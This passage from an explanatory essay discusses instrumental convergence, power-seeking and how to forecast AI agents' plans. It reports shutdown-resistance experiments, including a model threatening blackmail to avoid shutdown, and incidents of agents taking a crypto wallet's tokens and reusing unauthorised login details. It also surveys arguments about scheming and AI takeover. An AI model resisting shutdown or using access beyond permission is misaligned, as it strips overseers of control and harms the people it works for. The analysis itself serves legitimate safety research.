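Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions caused the remaining resistance. When they added to the strengthened instructions that the models could comply by continuing to request problems as usual, resistance disappeared completely in the three leading models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This is evidence against self-preservation as the cause, since the threat of replacement would have given a self-preserving model more reason to resist.

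Another experiment is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too. But he doesn't think shutdown experiments show that future models will resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe. In the Palisade study, which he considered the most comprehensive test as of 2026, resisting did no significant harm, all the models had the same task, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models may even be evidence against widespread resistance.

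That interpretation gives a lot of weight to the runs with clear instructions. Without clear instructions, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs, and users who give a model a task may not think to tell it what to do if someone tries to shut it down. Newer models have replaced all three, and a predictor can't assume their successors will resist at the same rates.

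## Acquiring resources and power

Even an agent that keeps running can achieve little without money, energy, materials or computing power. A predictor that knows the agent's goal can test for resources as it would for any other feature, by finding the best plan that does without them and checking whether it falls short of the optimum by more than the slack. The result usually depends on the amount of resources in question.

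Suppose an agent has to find a bug in a program and can rent computers for the search. It gains 100 points for finding the bug and loses 1 point for each computer it rents. Each computer halves the chance that the bug stays hidden, so the agent's expected value with n computers is 100 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) − n.

| Computers | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 49 | 84.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 88.0 | 87.0 |

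The best plan uses six computers. At slack 5, meaning within 5 points of the best, every near-optimal plan uses between four and twelve. Using no computers loses 92.4 points, using three loses 7.9, and using five loses only 0.6. So the predictor can be confident that the agent will rent some computers, but would be wrong to forecast that it will rent as many as it can. Even if computers were free and each extra one helped a little, the agent could stop at five and stay within 5 points of the best.

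### Some resources or extreme amounts

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin uses a similar distinction to criticize the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be doing nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the goal, even though it can't make success more likely than it would be if the applicant did nothing.

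Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a particular alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is worrying only if those are the agent's only two choices. It would be more worrying if acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources also promoted almost any goal, but for many goals it doesn't help. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

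More resources always seem to help with open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Even for an open-ended goal, having vast resources is different from pursuing them, which takes effort and can fail disastrously.

The gum example holds less well for an agent that maximizes its chance of success exactly. A second dollar is useful if the first one falls down a drain, and a hundred dollars would pay for a taxi to another shop if this one is shut. These gains are tiny, so an agent that accepts slightly less than the best possible chance can ignore them, but a perfect maximizer would take the extra money if getting it had no downside.

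### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) sets out conditions under which an agent with no interest in people still wouldn't leave them alone. Its model divides the universe into regions, and the agent acts in all of them at every step. Some actions require resources, and some produce resources that the agent can use in any region. Each region's final state earns a score, and the agent maximizes the total. The agent is indifferent to a region if every final state there earns the same score, so all it can gain there is resources to use elsewhere.

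A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that yields new resources and permanently uses up none. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but pay it back later. Every optimal strategy takes resources from a region to which the agent is indifferent if three conditions hold:

- The region offers a cheap lunch that the agent can start with resources it isn't using elsewhere.
- The lunch supplies what the agent needs for some plan in the other regions.
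- That plan is better than anything the agent could do in the other regions without extra resources.

If only the first condition holds, at least one optimal strategy takes the resources, but another may leave them. The agent has no use for the resources, so it does equally well either way.

The result extends to regions that the agent does care about. Let G be the amount that the extra resources add to the score elsewhere, and let D be the difference between the region's best and worst possible scores. At worst, taking the resources loses D in the region itself, so every optimal strategy takes some if G is greater than D. By the same reasoning, every near-optimal strategy does so if

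G > D + ε.

The agent may therefore leave a region alone if taking its resources would use up more than it gains, if it has no use for them, or if it cares enough about the region's present state. The agent can take resources from more than one region, so it won't leave one alone just because others are richer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land on Earth receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about another 100 million joules. They think a powerful agent that didn't care about people would probably find this energy worth collecting. Such an agent would trade with people only while it gained more by trading than by taking things by force.

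Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how much an agent takes. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose the agent starts with no energy and wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which holds three 0s. It is indifferent to region H, which also holds three bits.

Using only region A, the agent can burn one bit to flip another, for a score of 1. If it burns one or two of H's bits, it can score 2, and if it burns all three, it can score 3. At slack 0.5, every near-optimal plan burns all three of H's bits. At slack 1.5, every near-optimal plan still burns at least one of them but may leave the other two untouched.

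Giving the agent an interest in H doesn't protect H. If 1s in H also earn points, the agent turns H's bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. However, this is partly because agents in the Bit Universe can only want more 1s. An agent that valued keeping H unchanged more than the energy from burning it would leave it alone. The model also assumes that the agent knows what every action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the model can't show when a less capable agent would find a way to take the resources.

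### Power as a larger set of possibilities

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about the world. In this analysis, a *lottery* is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and an agent has more power if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries. To represent ignorance about goals, Tarsney uses a *random agent*, which maximizes expected value for a goal drawn at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike and doesn't rule out any goal, except that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The agent picks at random between equally good options.

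Suppose a random agent has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power of a given kind is then a convergent instrumental goal in one of three grades:

- *weakly*, if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position;
- *strictly*, if the agent is more likely to choose it;
- *absolutely*, if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Each must hold for every way of drawing the goal that meets the conditions.

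Imagine that a council will turn an empty site into a park, a school or a market, each with probability 1/3. The agent can stay out of the decision, or it can join a committee that lets it raise any one of the three probabilities to 1/2 and lower the other two to 1/4. Joining raises its expected value by

1/6 × (value of its favourite − average value of the other two).

This is positive unless the agent values all three equally, so a random agent is certain to join. In Tarsney's terms, the original lottery lies in the *interior* of the new set, so the agent can move away from it in every direction, and one of them must be an improvement.

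Now suppose the committee can only move probability from the school to the market. The agent can still leave the probabilities at 1/3 each, so joining keeps its original lottery available and adds new ones. The original lottery now lies on the edge of the new set. An agent that prefers the market to the school gains by joining, while one that prefers the school gains nothing and chooses at random whether to join. If ties between the two are negligible, a random agent joins with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. Power is therefore strictly but not absolutely convergent when the new set merely includes the old one.

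In the first case, we also can't be certain that the agent will join if it is only near-optimal. If it values the park at 0.6 and the other two at 0.5, joining gains it less than 0.02, so with a slack of 0.02 it may stay out.

Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Power is useful when getting it requires no sacrifice, but so are birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the results also concern what agents will give up for power. When the original lottery is in the interior of the new set, any random agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the extra power. When it is on the edge, only some agents will.

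Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power widen an agent's possibilities in every direction, but admits that this is an idealization. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Money saved for a house, for example, can't also pay for a year abroad.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

When two positions offer different possibilities, there may be no general answer to which one gives more power. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

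An easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0.

| Agent | Value of veto | Value of boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.917 |
| Hard to please | 0.111 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto so it can avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the boost to make the one good outcome more likely. A predictor who expects mostly easy-to-please agents should therefore forecast the veto, and one who expects mostly hard-to-please agents should forecast the boost, even if both know nothing about which outcomes the agent likes. No ranking of the veto and the boost by power can be right for both predictors, so no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

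The easy-to-please agent loses 0.083 by choosing the boost, while the hard-to-please agent loses 0.139 by choosing the veto. At slack 0.1, a predictor who knew the agent's type could therefore forecast the hard-to-please agent's choice but not the easy-to-please agent's.

Tarsney makes an exception for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It is worth 1 to both agents, the most any position could be worth, and nearly absolute power is worth almost as much. But a hard-to-please agent that already had the boost would accept up to a 75% chance of ending up with an outcome worth 0 to get absolute power, while an easy-to-please agent that already had the veto would accept no risk.

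Convergence may therefore be more useful for predicting AI systems with a real chance of controlling almost everything than for systems surrounded by strong rivals. One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, one person's power would limit another's.

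### Agents that care how they get there

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds much weaker tendencies, mainly because the agent may care about its own actions as well as their results. In the council example, the agent might value a park it lobbied for differently from one the council chose unprompted. Joining the committee then no longer leaves open every outcome the agent could have had by staying out.

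Gallow treats the values of all these possible histories as independent random draws, distributed symmetrically around the same average. In a one-off choice between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, regardless of how many resources each brings. But Gallow does find three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** An option's expected value is an average over its possible results, and averages vary less than single draws. An option with one sure result is therefore more likely to be very good or very bad, so among three or more options it has a better chance of being the best. If the values of results are normally distributed, the spread of an option's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 1 for a sure result, 0.71 for a coin toss, and 0.58 for three equally likely results. The effect can be small, as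 in Gallow's illustration, where the agent chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

An agent that can take a prize today or wait and choose from four others will usually wait, because waiting gives it more choices. For the same reason, the room with three exits was better than shutdown for most goals.

**Keeping the same desires.** Suppose an agent will choose between two prizes but can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose the first. Keeping its desires leaves two possible histories open, and changing them leaves one. If the three histories' values come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability two-thirds.

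None of these amounts to a tendency to gather resources. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance, and new technology may leave more to chance. The bias towards options that lead to more choices later can put an agent's life at risk. If the safe option ends the game, but playing Russian roulette leads to another choice each time the agent survives, a random agent will often play.

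A bias also doesn't make any particular action likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

The 50/50 result has little bearing on resources, because it covers one-off choices and resources are useful mainly for what the agent can do with them later. The bias towards later choices is more relevant, since saving money leaves more choices open than spending it. How much this matters depends on how much the agent cares about the means it uses. Tarsney grants that an agent could be strongly averse to seeking power, so no forecast of power-seeking is certain. But a predictor who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction, so a tendency to seek power may remain.

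### Does an agent have to keep its goal?

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent has no obligation to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. Whether giving up the goal was wise is a question about choosing ends, which instrumental rationality doesn't cover.

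Someone who intends to run a marathon and believes that this requires training is inconsistent if they don't intend to train. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a common account lets them resolve the inconsistency by deciding to train, giving up the marathon, or no longer believing that training is necessary, and it doesn't favour training over giving up.

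In an online discussion titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a reader objected that the debate was only about words. The reader was worried about agents that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Whatever we call that attitude, an agent that has it will try to keep it.

For prediction, the dispute is about which agents the method covers. Suppose a paperclip maker scores its plans by the number of paperclips that will ever exist. A plan to lose interest in paperclips tomorrow scores badly, so near-optimal plans don't include that change unless it would lead to more paperclips. Southan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that every rational agent judges plans this way. An agent that cared only about acting on whatever goal it had at the time could let its goal change without losing anything.

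### What language-model agents have taken

Yufei He and colleagues created the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to test whether language models show signs of pursuing convergent instrumental goals. It contains 76 written tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested. No category is specifically about acquiring money or computing power.

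*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The judge found the behaviour in 25% of answers after the model had trained on example answers, and in 38% after it had trained on preferences between answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions such as maths and code, the rate rose to 46% early on but fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate was 36% after training on example answers and 22% at the end.

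Alparslan and colleagues note that getting a maths or coding problem right gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources. If so, some of the best policies in training acquire nothing, and we wouldn't expect training to reward acquiring resources. But the numbers are rough, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak. The benchmark also measures what models write about a scenario, which may differ from what they do with access to real accounts.

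Some agents with such access have taken resources without permission. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. In June 2026, the company asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed to pay fees on a test network to test the app and couldn't get free tokens for them, so it paid with tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value.

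The model needed tokens because any plan that included the test required paying the fees. But it didn't have to take the tokens from that wallet. It could have asked for some, or reported that it couldn't run the test. Someone who knew only the task could have predicted that the model would look for tokens, but to predict the theft, they would also have needed to know how the model treated permission.

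*RSIGym* (2026) reports a similar case involving computing power. The researchers gave AI agents a budget, usually $500 a run, to improve another model. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found the login details for the account that covered its own running costs, which the researchers billed separately. It used them to send requests to about 14 other models, although the rules allowed it to get help only from Opus 5. It checked its balance before and after to confirm that the requests weren't charged to its budget. A monitoring agent reported the behaviour, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06, so it is unclear how much more the agent would have taken.

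In the same experiments, agents often left part of their budget unspent. Over five runs with a total budget of $2,500, spending ranged from 6.5% for an agent using GPT-6 Sol to 83% for one using Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers doubled the budget for four runs, three scored higher and one scored lower, and none spent all the money.

An agent in another experiment, *RSI Arena* (2026), stopped even earlier. The agent, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash, had six days to train a model but quit after 12 hours, leaving $293 and 981 hours of processor time unused. Its model had just answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written, so the remaining resources could have raised the score on that test by only one question.

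## What most successful plans have in common

The agent that left $293 unspent had a fairly easy task. For a much harder goal, nearly every plan that works might involve taking control of resources and removing opposition. Rob Bensinger makes this claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) as part of his argument that advanced AI would probably kill everyone.

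### From hard goals to dangerous plans

By a plan, Bensinger means a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard to reach. His example of a hard goal is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a human brain. He imagines picking a plan at random from everything that anyone could write in a formal language, with odds that depend on the plan's length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve the goal. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill all humans, for three reasons:

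- The goal is so hard that achieving it usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do great damage.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates threats.
- Human bodies and the food, water, air and sunlight that keep them alive are resources, and humans are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI.

These reasons apply no matter who or what came up with the plan. Bensinger thinks the "vast majority" of plans for reaching such a hard goal are unsafe, though he grants that some are safe.

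The third reason depends on how many resources a plan takes. Just as the bug-finding agent didn't need every computer it could rent, a plan that needs a lot of energy may still leave people enough to live on. Bensinger's argument holds only if the goal is so demanding, or human interference so likely, that plans which leave people alone usually fail.

Applying the argument to AI, he says current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly chosen plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a good approximation. He argues that we are used to plans being safe because they are weak, or because human brains with a shared psychology made them. He expects AI systems to lack that psychology and not to stay weak.

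### From all plans to most plans

If every successful plan were dangerous, we could predict danger just from knowing that the AI's plan will succeed. But if even one successful plan is safe, the prediction depends on how likely the AI is to choose a safe one. "Most plans" has no definite meaning until we give each plan a weight.

Suppose a safe plan has a 40% chance of success. A dangerous plan that also seizes resources has an 80% chance, but takes 10 more bits to write down. Under a common convention, each extra bit halves a plan's weight, so the dangerous plan has 1/1,024 of the safe plan's weight. Multiplying each plan's weight by its chance of success gives 0.4 for the safe plan and about 0.0008 for the dangerous one. If the chosen plan succeeds, it is therefore 512 times as likely to be the safe plan, even though the dangerous plan is twice as likely to succeed.

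Dangerous plans can make up for this by being numerous. The table gives the probability that a successful plan is dangerous.

| | Each extra bit halves the weight | All plans weigh the same |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous plan | 0.2% | 67% |
| 5,120 dangerous plans | 91% | 99.99% |

So resource-gathering plans must have enough total weight as well as succeed more often, and Bensinger doesn't estimate that weight. More importantly, an AI system's training, not a plan's length, determines how likely the system is to come up with that plan, so a predictor needs to know which plans training makes likely. The theorems about relabelled reward functions don't answer that question either.

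### Counting arguments

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a style of reasoning meant to work without this knowledge. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In a report on scheming AI, for example, Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that many different goals could lead an AI to behave well in training in order to gain power later, whereas behaving well for honest reasons requires a fairly specific goal. Training would then be more likely to produce a schemer.

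In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to all 992 training problems. Almost all of these functions get the other problems wrong. By the counting argument, the network should memorize its training problems and fail on new ones, but in practice such networks learn to add.

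Networks generalize even though they are able to memorize. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on data outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Many of them had weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%, so ordinary training passed near many bad solutions and still ended at a good one.

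Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides the possibilities. If the only possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", anything has a 50% chance. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less.

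### What should we count?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the addition example counts the wrong things. He considers a program that has to predict points on a straight line. Many different programs produce the same line, because adding comments or other material that does nothing to the simplest program leaves its predictions unchanged. So there are many ways to learn the line, although there seems to be only one, just as there are many ways to memorize the known points and predict anything elsewhere.

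Suppose programs are 100 bits long, and it takes 20 bits to specify the line and 50 bits to memorize the points. A program for the line has 80 bits to spare, so there are 2^80 such programs. A memorizing program has 50 bits to spare, which it can use to choose its other predictions, so there are 2^50 such programs. Memorizing programs produce many more distinct functions, but programs for the line outnumber them by about a billion to one. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the learner will find the line.

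Belrose and Pope's side answered that this makes a substantial assumption about what is likely by giving shorter descriptions much more weight, and that reasoning about abstract computers may not carry over to neural networks. Hubinger responded that the weighting follows from making each bit of the program equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both counts therefore treat a set of possibilities as equally likely, but the set is functions in one count and the values of each bit in the other. He also said that he had used the formal argument to show a mistake in the essay, and that it wasn't his real reason for worrying about deceptive AI.

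Another reply, by Steven Byrnes, tries to defend the original worry. He argues that specifying helpfulness as an AI's goal takes more bits than leaving the goal unspecified and letting whatever happens to fill the gap become the goal. A bias towards simplicity could therefore favour an arbitrary goal, and an AI that can scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. Byrnes accepts that deception requires extra computation, so a training process that favours fast computation would count against scheming, though perhaps only very slightly.

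The game CoinRun provides some counterevidence. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that the program, which had run to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin, learned to seek the coin once researchers randomized its position in just a couple of per cent of training levels. Many odd goals would also have fitted those levels, but training didn't produce them. This shows that a small amount of varied data can rule out many unwanted goals for a simple program. The result doesn't address Byrnes's argument, because the CoinRun program was far too limited to work out that it should behave well until training was over.

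### Which solutions training finds

One can measure how common a behaviour is by the share of a network's possible weight settings that produce it, instead of counting functions or programs. According to the *volume hypothesis*, most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so training finds good solutions mainly because they occupy more of the weight space.

Belrose's later work supports a version of this. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the size of the region of weight settings around a trained network that behave almost identically to it. For a small language model, Pythia 31M, the chance that random weights fall in this region is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Networks that had memorized their data occupied even smaller regions than networks that generalized well.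 This favours counting weight settings over counting functions, as Hubinger's reply would suggest. But Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training picks solutions purely by their volume and their fit to the data, is probably false for real networks.

Peleg and Hein (2024) tested the hypothesis in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* by drawing weights at random until a network fit its training data perfectly. These networks did worse on new data than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors. However, random drawing is so slow that the researchers could use at most 32 training examples.

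Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a technique from physics to estimate the results of random drawing without waiting for a lucky draw. They studied three small image-recognition networks, whose weights could take only two values, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. Gradient descent's advantage over random drawing generally shrank as the data grew. This could explain why earlier studies with little data found a large advantage while those with more data did not.

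Volume isn't always the whole explanation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves this for matrix factorization, a simplified model of neural networks. When the network is wide compared with its depth, most solutions that fit the data generalize badly, and only gradient descent finds the good ones.

These results make it very unlikely that training picks uniformly among all functions that fit the data, so simply counting those functions is a poor guide to which one it picks. The results are much weaker evidence about goals, because the experiments measure how well networks do on new examples similar to the training data, and a schemer would do just as well on those as an honest system. To predict which plans an AI will choose in a new situation, we would need similar measurements of its behaviour in situations where honest and scheming systems act differently.

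### Quantilizers

An agent designed by Jessica Taylor shows how a forecast about most plans depends on their weights. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the agent, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans a person might choose, weighted by how likely the person is to choose them. It ranks these plans by how well they achieve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q. At q = 1, it just imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it always picks the best plan the person might conceivably have chosen.

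Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each probability there by q to make them add up to 1. It never chooses plans below the cut-off. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Adding this up over all the harmful plans gives the same limit for harm. If h is the probability of a harmful plan under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer does harm with probability at most h/q. If one plan in a million is harmful and q is 0.01, the limit is

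0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

The bound covers the worst case, in which all the harmful plans rank among the best. It rises to one in a thousand at q = 0.001 and reaches 1 at q = 0.000001, because the top fraction could then be all harmful plans. If harmful plans ranked no higher than others, the chance of harm would stay at one in a million for any q. Bensinger's second reason, that seizing resources makes success more likely, suggests something closer to the worst case.

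The same calculation tests Bensinger's claim for any weighting of plans. If a fraction s of the plans succeed and a fraction h are harmful, the share of successful plans that are harmful is at most h/s. With h at one in a million and s at one in a thousand, at most one successful plan in a thousand is harmful. For most successful plans to be harmful, harmful plans must be more than half as common as successful ones. This is plausible for random text, where almost no plan succeeds, and less plausible for human plans to do ordinary things. But for a goal as hard as whole-brain emulation, successful human plans might be rarer than one in a million, and then the bound would rule out nothing.

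A similar limit applies to a system that generates N plans and picks the best. It can pick a harmful plan only if one is among the N, which happens with probability at most N × h. Picking the best of 100 plans therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital that asks a language model for N ways to run an operation and chooses the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If N is large enough, they expect the system to choose something like cleaning the room forever and never operating. That would be bad for the patient, but it isn't a plot to take over the hospital. Whether a predictor should expect endless cleaning or a takeover depends on what the language model tends to propose.

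### What the trusted distribution must be like

The trusted distribution must already make harm rare, including harm that the agent's goal ignores. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, requires only that the demonstrated plans do little hidden harm on average. *When to use quantilization* gives the reason, which is that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

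If the hidden cost averages k under the trusted distribution, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Suppose k is 2 points, and the average visible score is 50 at q = 1, 80 at q = 0.1 and 90 at q = 0.01. Subtracting k/q leaves guaranteed average scores of 48, 60 and −110. In this example, moderate selection (q = 0.1) gives a better guarantee than imitating the trusted distribution (q = 1), but stronger selection (q = 0.01) gives a much worse one.

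This guarantee assumes that plans can be much worse than they look but not much better. If an ordinary plan might have a huge hidden benefit, a quantilizer could miss it by choosing only from the top fraction of plans. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either imitation or choosing the best-looking plan gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

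The limit also applies to each choice separately, so an agent that uses q = 0.1 for each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to 10^10 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Choosing the whole plan at once avoids this.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading goals. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score depended on how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theory assumes. In a 2026 discussion in the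 newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a contributor still described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

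## Showing that no good plan lacks the feature

A forecast that every good plan has some feature doesn't depend on how the predictor weights plans, but one overlooked good plan without the feature can make it wrong. To forecast that the agent's plan will have the feature, the predictor has to rule out every good plan that lacks it, including plans nobody has thought of. Forecasting success is easier, because the predictor needs to find only one good plan, and any it missed can only improve the result.

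The delivery robot's best trip, for example, was worth 96, and skipping the charge seemed to lose 30 points. Now suppose the robot can also hitch a ride on a passing truck, and that this trip is worth 95 and needs no charging. Skipping the charge then loses only 1 point. At slack 5, a predictor who didn't know about the truck would still be right to expect a score of at least 91, but could be wrong to expect the robot to charge.

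The predictor doesn't need to know exactly how good the best plan without the feature is. Suppose they know of a plan worth v and can show that no plan lacking the feature is worth more than U. The agent then loses at least v − U by doing without the feature, so every near-optimal policy has it if

ε < v − U.

If the predictor could show that no trip without charging is worth more than 80, the loss from not charging would be at least 96 − 80 = 16, and charging would be a shared feature at any slack below 16. One known plan is enough to give v. U is harder to find because it has to cover plans that aren't on the predictor's list.

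### Searching every plan

In a small enough game, a computer can check every possible sequence of moves. If the first player in tic-tac-toe opens in a corner, eight squares remain, and the players can fill them in at most 40,320 orders. Checking them all confirms that the second player has to take the centre to be sure of a draw. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw with a human who knows the basic strategies.

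That is true only if the player has no options besides the moves on the board. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Searching the game's possible moves can't rule this out, because the game takes place on a computer in the real world.

AI planning programs also start from a complete list of possible actions, but there are usually far too many sequences of actions to search. Instead, they can look for landmarks, which are facts that are true at some point in every valid plan. In principle, a program can test a fact by removing every action that would make it true and checking whether the remaining actions can still reach the goal. If they can't, the fact is a landmark. But Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as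 any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and no known method is fast in every case.

They therefore use a simplified test:

1. Remove every action that makes the fact true.
2. Ignore everything that the remaining actions make false.
3. Check whether the goal is still reachable.

In the simplified problem, a fact stays true once it becomes true. A computer can therefore quickly check whether the goal is reachable by adding facts until it reaches the goal or can't add any more. Any plan that works in the real problem also works in the simplified one, because nothing is harder to do there. So if the simplified problem has no solution without a particular fact, neither does the real one, and that fact is a landmark.

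The test can miss landmarks, though. Suppose the robot starts with a full battery, empties it on the way to the customer, and then needs to drive home. It has to recharge at the customer's house, so being plugged in there is a landmark. But the test ignores the loss of charge, so the robot seems able to get home without recharging. A predictor who relies on this test will therefore make too few forecasts rather than false ones.

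Hoffmann and colleagues find facts worth testing by working backwards from the goal and looking for conditions shared by the earliest actions that could achieve it. In one of their examples, the shortest route from city A to city D goes through E, so E becomes a candidate landmark. E then fails the test because a traveller can also go through B and C. People who know only the usual way of doing something can also mistake one of its steps for a necessary one, but they have no test to correct them.

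The test can give the wrong answer if its list of actions is incomplete. If the list leaves out the truck, the test will indicate that the robot has to charge, even though it doesn't.

### Physical limits

Physical laws apply to every plan, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If the customer lives 100 metres higher than the robot, getting a 5 kg parcel there takes at least 4,900 joules. But that energy can come from the truck's engine, so the robot doesn't necessarily need a charged battery. A predictor can often use physics to show that a plan needs some amount of energy, time or material, but would have to know much more about the available options to say where the agent will get it.

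### Power systems at different costs

Energy researchers can rule out infinitely many plans without checking each one. They describe a power system with linear equations and inequalities, so a computer can find, for example, the least wind power that any system below a given cost can have.

In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) did this for a European electricity system that runs entirely on renewable energy. They call an investment a "must-have" if all near-optimal systems include it. The table lists what the system can leave out as its allowed cost rises. Each row is a separate choice, so a system that costs 10% more can't leave out both wind and solar power.

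| Extra cost allowed | What the system can do without |
|---|---|
| 1% | A third of its solar capacity |
| 4% | All onshore wind |
| 7.5% | All offshore wind |
| 10% | All solar power |

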